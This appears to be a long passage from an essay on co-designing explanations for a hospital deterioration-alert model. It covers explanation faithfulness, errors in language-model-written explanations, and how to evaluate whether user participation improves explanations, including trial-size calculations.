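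The objection is stronger for the deep neural networks and language models that Afroogh and colleagues mainly discuss. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods for highlighting parts of an image produced similar pictures even after the researchers randomised the model's parameters. Letting a panel choose the colours for such pictures would not help the panel learn anything about the model.

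Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a system's outputs, much as patients rely on tested medicines without knowing how they work. That is good advice for deciding whether to use a model at all, but a good average record doesn't help a patient whose score was calculated from someone else's blood result. Afroogh and colleagues do not reject participation itself, and they recommend designing training data with experts in the field.

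Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue more narrowly, in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, that faithfulness is usually necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers test it in ways that can give conflicting results. (The survey of conference papers that Srinivas describes comes from the same project.) One test randomises the model to see whether the explanation changes, another alters the inputs that the explanation marks as important, and a third retrains the model. A team that calls its explanation faithful should therefore name the test it used.

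They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. The sample is small, but a hospital team may well do no better than these experienced respondents.

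Moshkovitz and colleagues leave room for user involvement. They want researchers to define whom an explanation serves and for what purpose, which is hard to do without users. Like Afroogh and colleagues, they also give good reason to test the explanation method before the first session with users. An engineer can change inputs and scramble the model to see whether the explanation responds as it should. If it doesn't, the team should find another method before recruiting anyone.

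Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer models simple enough to read directly, where feasible. With five inputs, the hospital could try a table of points that the doctor adds up herself, so that the calculation would serve as the explanation.

### Explanation as a design process

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, first ask who needs an explanation, then what it should explain and how the team should deliver it. They argue that pursuing faithfulness often puts the model's internal logic ahead of what matters to users. For example, a list of how much each factor contributed to a decision may be accurate but leave a patient no better able to challenge it.

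This criticism of how teams choose what to explain is fair, but it doesn't justify a false answer to the question they choose. Clinicians might decide they don't need to know why the score is 42% and would rather see which of the patient's results are abnormal. The team could then list lactate and heart rate under "abnormal results" and leave out the hour without misdescribing the model. Given the confusion in the Canadian COVID-19 project, it would still need to separate this list clearly from the reasons for the score.

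Dhar and colleagues describe an invented model that predicts whether heart failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They choose SHAP to explain its predictions and suggest a bar chart for the doctor, with a recent emergency admission at +0.24, low sodium at +0.18 and high blood pressure at +0.15. They add a plain-language sentence that attributes the high risk mainly to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions". The sentence replaces high blood pressure with a factor that was not among the chart's top three. This may just be a slip in an illustration, but a doctor who read only the sentence would have no reason to doubt it. Dhar and colleagues warn that text can create a false sense of understanding.

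### Explanations written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write such sentences, and the models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the SHAP values behind 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. They asked each model to explain the three most important factors to the person concerned, then checked the explanations against those values.

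Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at stating whether a factor had counted for or against the person (98.6% correct), and GPT-4o mini was the worst (71.2%). In 86% of such mistakes, the model presented a favourable factor as a reason for the bad decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion data, one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Two other models told some students with no failed classes that they had struggled in the past.

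The mistakes were more common for women. More women than men in the promotion data had one to five years' experience, and GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A panel that read a few of these texts might not notice, because each one makes sense by itself.

More capable models make far fewer such mistakes, and newer ones may do even better. But even at 98.6% accuracy, with three factors in each text, up to about four texts in 100 would give the wrong direction for a factor. A hospital can reduce this risk by using fixed sentences that software fills in from the SHAP values. It can also check each text automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from a text, compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections.

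Such checks matter in co-design because participants will probably prefer written explanations to SHAP output. In *NEURON* (2026), a study of a clinical system, written explanations scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, while SHAP output scored 0.558. The written explanations covered about 94% of the SHAP contributions by size, which is encouraging, but an explanation can mention a factor and still misstate the direction of its effect.

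Checking is much harder when a language model explains its own answer, because there is no table of contributions to compare with the text. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the concepts behind their answers. When the researchers removed each concept from the question and asked again, the answer changed only 23.3% of the time. The other concepts may still have played a part. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, removing one will not change the answer, even if the model used both.

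By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help, on average, to predict how the models behave. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from small ones, led every model that used them to make a wrong prediction. Readers may not notice which explanations are misleading. In a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that models' reasoning and after-the-fact explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

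### Which requests to grant

For each request, the team can check whether everything on the screen, including what the layout implies, would still be true of the model, and whether a reader could still find any large or suspicious contribution.

- **Grant** the request if the answer to both questions is yes.
- **Grant it with a warning** if the screen would be accurate but a reader could easily draw a false conclusion from it.
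- **Refuse** it if the screen would state or imply something false, or would hide a large or suspicious contribution. The team should then take the concern behind the request to whoever controls the model.

| Request | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the bars with text | Grant | Fixed sentences take their figures from the SHAP values |
| Group the smallest contributions | Grant | Each is smaller than anything on display, and a tap lists them |
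| Show today's scans and treatments | Grant with a warning | "The score does not use these" |
| Show the score with normal creatinine | Grant with a warning | "This is not the effect of treating him" |
| Have a language model write the reasons | Grant with a warning | Software checks each text, and the figures stay one tap away |
| Hide the hour | Refuse | It is a large contribution and may reveal a flaw |
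| Say how much mannitol would lower the risk | Refuse | The model does not estimate the effects of treatment |
| List arm weakness as a reason for the score | Refuse | The model did not use it, though staff could record it separately |

A warning should appear next to the figure it qualifies. There should be few warnings, because a doctor on a night shift will not read five. A warning also doesn't make a false statement acceptable. If a list headed "reasons for this score" omits the hour, a footnote saying that the list may be incomplete is not enough.

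Testing, not a vote, should settle whether a statement is true of the model. Where possible, an engineer should run the test in front of the panel, so that participants can see for themselves why a request was refused. The participants may also have found a real fault, as the clinicians who objected to the hour perhaps did. If the hospital will not hide the hour and cannot retrain the model, the panel could reasonably ask the hospital to switch off the alert.

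## Testing whether co-design produced better explanations

After an engineer has confirmed that a screen is faithful and the panel has approved it, the hospital still doesn't know whether the screen helps anyone, whether the panel really shared the decisions, or whether the design team would have made an equally good screen alone. A project can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a panel with real power could choose a poor screen, or one designer could produce a good screen without the panel changing any of the ideas in it.

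| Question | Suitable evidence | What that evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation help? | Decisions by new readers on old cases, with and without it | Who made it, and how |
| Did participants share the decisions? | Records of requests and disagreements; participants' own accounts | Whether the result is any good |
| Did sharing them improve the explanation? | A comparison with explanations made without participation | Whether people had a right to take part anyway |

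### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers by Rong and colleagues, groups what researchers measure into trust, understanding, usability, and how well a person and an AI system perform together. The table applies some of these measures to the ward.

| Measure | How the ward could take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Doctors rate the screen from 1 to 7 | Whether they read it correctly |
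| Stated trust | Doctors fill in a questionnaire | Whether they follow the score |
| Observed trust | Count how often they follow correct and wrong scores | Why they followed them |
| Felt understanding | Doctors rate how well they understand the score | Whether they do |
| Tested understanding | Doctors predict the score for a new patient, or say whether higher creatinine would raise it | Whether this helps them treat anyone |
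| Spotting failures | Doctors say which scores are wrong | What they would do about it |
| Decisions | Doctors say whether they would call intensive care; record the time they take | What a family needs to know |

Ratings are the easiest of these to collect. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence makes it hard to compare explanation methods between studies. In the 65 user studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, researchers had at least partly validated only four of 28 trust questionnaires and five of 18 on understandability, meaning they had checked that the questions measure what they are supposed to. Trust was the feeling that these studies measured most often, but the review can't show how common it is as a measure in general, because its search required papers to mention trust, cognitive load or engagement.

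A better questionnaire would still record only what people say. Rong and colleagues found that ratings and behaviour often correlate weakly. In one study, people said they trusted a model but did not follow its suggestions. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied people without technical training who used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. A doctor who sees "breathing rate +12" may feel she understands the score until somebody asks what it would be if the patient breathed normally.

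The results in Rong and colleagues' review also depend on the measure. Their table of findings lists eight papers in which explanations improved people's sense of their own understanding and three in which they did not. On tests of understanding, eight papers report an improvement and seven report no improvement or a decline. Four papers are in both groups because their results varied with the explanation, data or task. About half of the papers that compared explanations with no explanation or random ones found an increase in trust.

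Rong and colleagues list nine papers in which explanations improved performance and three in which they did not, but this count gives small and large improvements equal weight. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled effect sizes from 27 articles. People who saw a prediction with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would score higher than about 54% of those without one. People who saw both performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI support, so most of the benefit came from the prediction.

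Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the average to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. Haag also found no clear difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The analysis covers only the accuracy of classification decisions, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation saves time or helps a patient to complain. It also averages over very different tasks, and some explanations may help much more than others. Still, a co-designed screen probably won't greatly improve the accuracy of a hospital's doctors.

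*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or medical concepts did better on both. This differs somewhat from Haag's finding about explanation types, though Ud Din and colleagues describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

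Trust is a poor target because the AI is sometimes wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including wrong ones, and did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing only how confident the AI was.

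Suppose the ward's doctors work through 20 old cases, in which the score points to the right decision 14 times and the wrong one six times. With screen A, a typical doctor follows 13 of the correct scores and five of the wrong ones, so she makes 14 correct decisions. With screen B, she follows 11 of the correct scores and two of the wrong ones, so she makes 15 correct decisions. Observed trust is higher with screen A, where she follows the score 18 times out of 20 instead of 13, but her decisions are slightly better with screen B.

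However, that result depends on how many wrong scores the hospital put in the test. If only two in 20 were wrong on the real ward, doctors with the same habits would make about 17 correct decisions with A and 15.5 with B. A test needs plenty of wrong scores to show whether doctors can spot them, so the hospital should report the two rates separately and then weight them by how often scores are wrong on the ward. It also has to decide how much worse a missed deterioration is than a needless call to intensive care.

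### What to compare the explanation with

Many user studies lack a suitable comparison. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies and report that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a baseline or placebo explanations. Placebo explanations contain no real information, so researchers use them to check whether any explanation would have had the same effect. The participants and settings in most of the studies also bear little resemblance to real users and conditions of use.

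An earlier review, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), found that most study designs did include a group with no explanation. The two reviews cover different papers and may define a baseline differently, so it is hard to tell whether practice has worsened. Neither review suggests that placebos are common.

Rong and colleagues point out that if a study compares only different explanations, one will always come out best, but the study won't show whether it was better than no explanation. A hospital that tested only its panel's screen against the design team's screen would have this problem. Adding a group that sees no explanation solves it, but people may respond well to any text that sounds like a reason. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that some researchers use uninformative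 or random explanations to counteract this.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested placebo explanations in a chess experiment. Online workers in the United States solved up to ten practice puzzles with advice from what they took to be an AI agent, then up to five test puzzles without it. When a worker made a mistake in practice, the agent recommended a move. One group got no explanation, and another got a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got a useful explanation, for example that the move used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. The researchers wrote all the explanations.

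| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

The score rewarded solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves. On the test, the group given useful explanations scored significantly higher than the placebo group, but not significantly higher than the group given no explanation. During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group given no explanation, so researchers who measured only practice might have recommended the placebo. The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much they thought the agent had explained.

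Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, but their data are too weak to show this. The survey found no significant difference, but with about 30 people in each group, it would usually miss one smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. They also write in the abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction, though people who got no explanation were no less satisfied than the others. The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. These problems don't undermine the paper's main lesson, which is that the test found a difference between explanations that the survey did not detect.

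On the ward, a placebo explanation might read "this score reflects the patient's recent measurements", with the same layout and about the same length as the real explanation. The hospital should use it only with past cases, because doctors should not have to read an uninformative explanation while treating a patient.

A trial should also check beforehand whether any explanation could improve the decision. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica's blog post about a paper she wrote with Guo and Ustun, recommends specifying the choice, the information available and how the outcome is scored, then calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Suppose calling intensive care after every alert would have been right in 84% of past cases, and perfect use of all the patient's data would have been right in 86%. A doctor who already calls every time could then gain at most two percentage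 points from any screen. Finding no difference between the panel's screen and the design team's would therefore provide very little evidence about co-design.

It also matters who judges the explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, many of them crowd workers, who may not behave as real users would. Of the 65 studies in Mangold and colleagues' set, 31 used only lay people. Lay participants are reasonable for testing a film recommender but not an alert for doctors. To test the family sheet, the hospital would need lay readers, including some who are tired, worried or unused to medical language.

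### Measuring the process

Bossen and colleagues list aims for participatory design, such as mutual learning and empowerment, and these need their own measures.

| Aspect | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The share of disagreements that the panel won | Subjects that never reached the agenda |
| Inclusion | Attendance and departures in each group, compared with the people the project set out to reach | Who came but stayed silent |
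| Mutual learning | Before and after the project, the panel predicts the model's scores and the designers predict which questions staff will ask | Whether either side used what it learned |
| Recognition | Participants say what they changed, and an outsider checks the record of requests | Influence that participants forgot or never noticed |
| Burden | Hours, pay and lost wages for each group | Whether people found it worthwhile |
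| Lasting influence | Whether the panel can still suspend the explanation a year later | Whether it would use that power well |

A single overall score would be misleading. If the panel won four of 12 disagreements, all four about colours, but lost the one over whether families should see the sheet, a score of 33% would overstate its influence. The team should therefore list the disputed decisions as well as count them. An outsider can use the signs of token participation described earlier to help interpret the list.

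Asking participants whether they enjoyed the workshops, like asking doctors whether they like a chart, measures only satisfaction. People may enjoy a workshop without having changed anything in the design. Someone outside the team should also ask the questions.

Mutual learning requires the designers to learn too. If they could predict staff questions no better after six meetings than before, the panel may have taught them almost nothing, even if it learned a lot about the model. The designers may also have known the ward well already, which only the accuracy of their initial prediction would show. In that case, the argument for drawing on the panel's knowledge was weak from the start.

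### Why the panel cannot judge its own screen

Taking a revised design back to the participants who helped make it, as Liao and colleagues did, is a good way to find misunderstandings but a poor way to measure benefit, because the participants are judging their own work. After 12 hours of meetings, they have a reason to like the result. They also know what each bar is supposed to mean, which a doctor on her first night shift does not.

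The panel members will also have learned about the system during their six meetings. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a music recommender that users could correct. People who received richer explanations at the start were no better at correcting its reasoning, and the most effective participants may have learned by using it. If the ward's panel does well on a test of understanding, that may be more because of the meetings than the screen. The 13 members benefit from what they learned there, but doctors who join the ward later will have only the screen.

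The usual remedy is to recruit new judges and not tell them who made which design. But a screen co-designed with staff on a hospital ward may work well because it uses their abbreviations and fits the way they hand over patients. Testing it only on staff from another hospital could miss that benefit, while testing it only on the ward would not show whether other hospitals should copy it. The hospital could recruit new judges from both the ward and elsewhere and report their results separately. If the screen helps only on that ward, other hospitals might do better to copy the co-design process than the screen itself.

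Small samples are another difficulty. The four design methods described earlier involved between five and 16 people each, which is enough to generate ideas but not to measure an effect. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well it was run, and adjust for sample size when there are fewer than 20. They admit these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

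A test can also have too few cases. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) criticises an experiment that divided 20 experts among ten conditions and tested each expert on five images. The favourable result for one method therefore came from two people and ten answers, and the five images may have happened to suit that method. The ward's 12 old cases could likewise suit the screen if the panel had seen them while designing it, so the hospital should set aside other cases for the final test.

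### The missing comparison

To find out whether participation improved an explanation, the hospital needs to know what the design team would have made without participants. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to co-designed or expert-designed explanations of the same model and compared their decisions. The reviews described here compare giving an explanation with giving none, or one type of explanation with another, and do not sort the results by who took part in the design.

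The closest comparison concerns explanations made for a particular task. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports on several projects in which popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance in the real uses that had motivated the methods. The researchers then built an aid for matching scientific papers with reviewers, which highlighted similar phrases in the submitted paper and a reviewer's profile. AIhub reports that people did better with this aid than with no explanation or a standard explanation of the model. This supports designing for a specific decision. Co-design sessions can help with that, but experts can also do it on their own, and the aid did not explain the model.

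Comparing published co-designed explanations with other published ones can't establish whether co-design made them better, because teams that choose co-design may also have more money, more patience or better designers. Even within one hospital, a co-designed explanation may be better simply because the team spent more time on it.

A simple first step is for the designers to make their best screen before the first session and set it aside. The hospital can later test it against the panel's version. However, the panel's version will have had more development time, so this comparison measures the effect of the whole project rather than of participation alone.

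A stronger test would give three separate teams the same model, time and budget:

- The first team works without users.
- The second team gets transcripts of interviews with staff and patients but makes all the decisions itself.
- The third team shares the decisions with a panel.

If the second and third teams' screens both did better than the first team's, and about equally well, the knowledge users brought would probably explain the improvement. If only the third team's did better, shared decisions or working together in person might have mattered. With only one team of each kind, differences in talent could also explain the results.

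### Four designs and 200 judges

Suppose the hospital leaves out the second kind of team and commissions four screens, two from panels and two from experts working alone. It randomly assigns 200 new doctors and nurses to the screens, 50 to each. Each person works through 20 old cases, and their score is the percentage of decisions they get right.

With 100 judges on each side, the trial looks substantial. But two people who use the same screen will tend to have more similar scores than two people who use different screens made in the same way, because some screens are simply better. Suppose this within-design correlation is 0.05, which means that differences between screens made in the same way account for 5% of the variation in scores. The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judges per design and ρ is the correlation:

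1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

Dividing 200 by 3.45 gives about 58. For the question of whether panels make better screens than experts, the 200 judges provide only as much information as about 58 judges who each saw a different screen. A correlation of 0.01 would raise that number to 134, and a correlation of 0.10 would lower it to 34. Four designs are too few to estimate the correlation well, so the hospital would have to assume a value.

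With only two designs on each side, one brilliant designer or one badly run panel could also decide the result. The next table shows the typical 95% margin of error for the difference between co-designed and expert-made screens. The calculation allows for the small number of designs and assumes a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the judges' scores.

| Designs on each side | Judges per design | Total judges | Equivalent independent judges | Margin, in percentage points |
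|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 58 | ±11.3 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,000 | 77 | ±9.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 200 | 103 | ±4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 138 | ±3.6 |

If the co-designed screens were six points ahead in the first trial, the true advantage of the process could plausibly be anywhere from minus 5 to 17 points. Spreading the same 200 judges over more designs would narrow this range a lot, while recruiting ten times as many judges would barely narrow it.

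The same trial can still help the hospital choose a screen. Comparing one panel's screen with one expert's requires only the 50 judges who saw each, and the margin of error is about ±4 points. The hospital could reasonably introduce the better screen, but it would be wrong to announce that co-design works, because that claim also covers screens that haven't been made yet.

Comparing ten designs made with a panel to ten made without one would require ten panels. At the 156 hours estimated earlier for each panel, participants would spend 1,560 hours in total, more than most hospitals could ask for. Ten hospitals could share the work, each making one screen with a panel and one without, then randomly dividing its own new staff between the two. Comparing the screens within each hospital would also keep differences between hospitals from affecting the results, and would test each screen in the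 hospital it was designed for.

Even this might not detect an effect of the size Haag found, 0.09 standard deviations, which is about one percentage point on the scale used here. The benefit of one explanation over another could well be smaller than the benefit of having any explanation. A trial with ten designs on each side could rule out a large advantage in accuracy, but not a small one. The hospital might learn more by measuring an outcome that an explanation affects directly, such as how often staff notice a blood result from the wrong patient.

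### If participation is owed anyway

People who support participation for democratic reasons may reply that users are owed a say in the design regardless of how the explanations score. In their view, a trial showing that experts choose better charts would not justify excluding users, just as evidence that experts choose better governments would not justify taking away people's votes.

One reader of Jessica's post made a similar argument, using the example of an AI counsellor that accurately advises a student not to study physics because she will probably regret it. The explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students who hear this might enrol out of indignation and do worse by the system's own measure, but the reader thinks they should still get the explanation, out of respect for them as persons. Jessica agreed that an account of explanations should cover cases where the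 formal decision problem leaves out something people value.

The same could be true of a panel. Former patients might insist that the family sheet show when a score used an old blood result, even if this makes the sheet slower to read. The sheet could then do worse on a comprehension test, although the patients might have chosen this deliberately because they care more about being able to complain.

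No experiment can show whether people have a right to take part, but a hospital can check whether it respected that right. It can use most of the process measures above and check whether participants could refuse the explanation or the alert. It can also ask patients outside the panel whether they accept the panel as speaking for them, and test whether a family can use the sheet to find a mistake and challenge it.

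Jessica's reader also wanted to know whether people feel that an AI system has respected their time and situation. This is worth asking, but the answers, like other ratings, depend partly on what people expected. Someone who expected nothing from the hospital may feel respected after one friendly meeting, while someone who knows her rights may feel insulted by a process that gave her more. The hospital should therefore compare what people say with the record of what they were able to change.

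The panel's right to take part does not include a right to mislead other patients. If families misread the panel's version twice as often as the experts' version, the hospital would have a good reason to send it back, even if the process had been exemplary. But under the democratic argument, the panel's version no longer has to beat the experts' version and only has to stay within a limit that the hospital and the panel agree on in advance, say five percentage points worse. With 50 judges per version and a margin of error of about ±4 points, the hospital could conclude that the panel's version met this standard if it scored no more than about one point lower.
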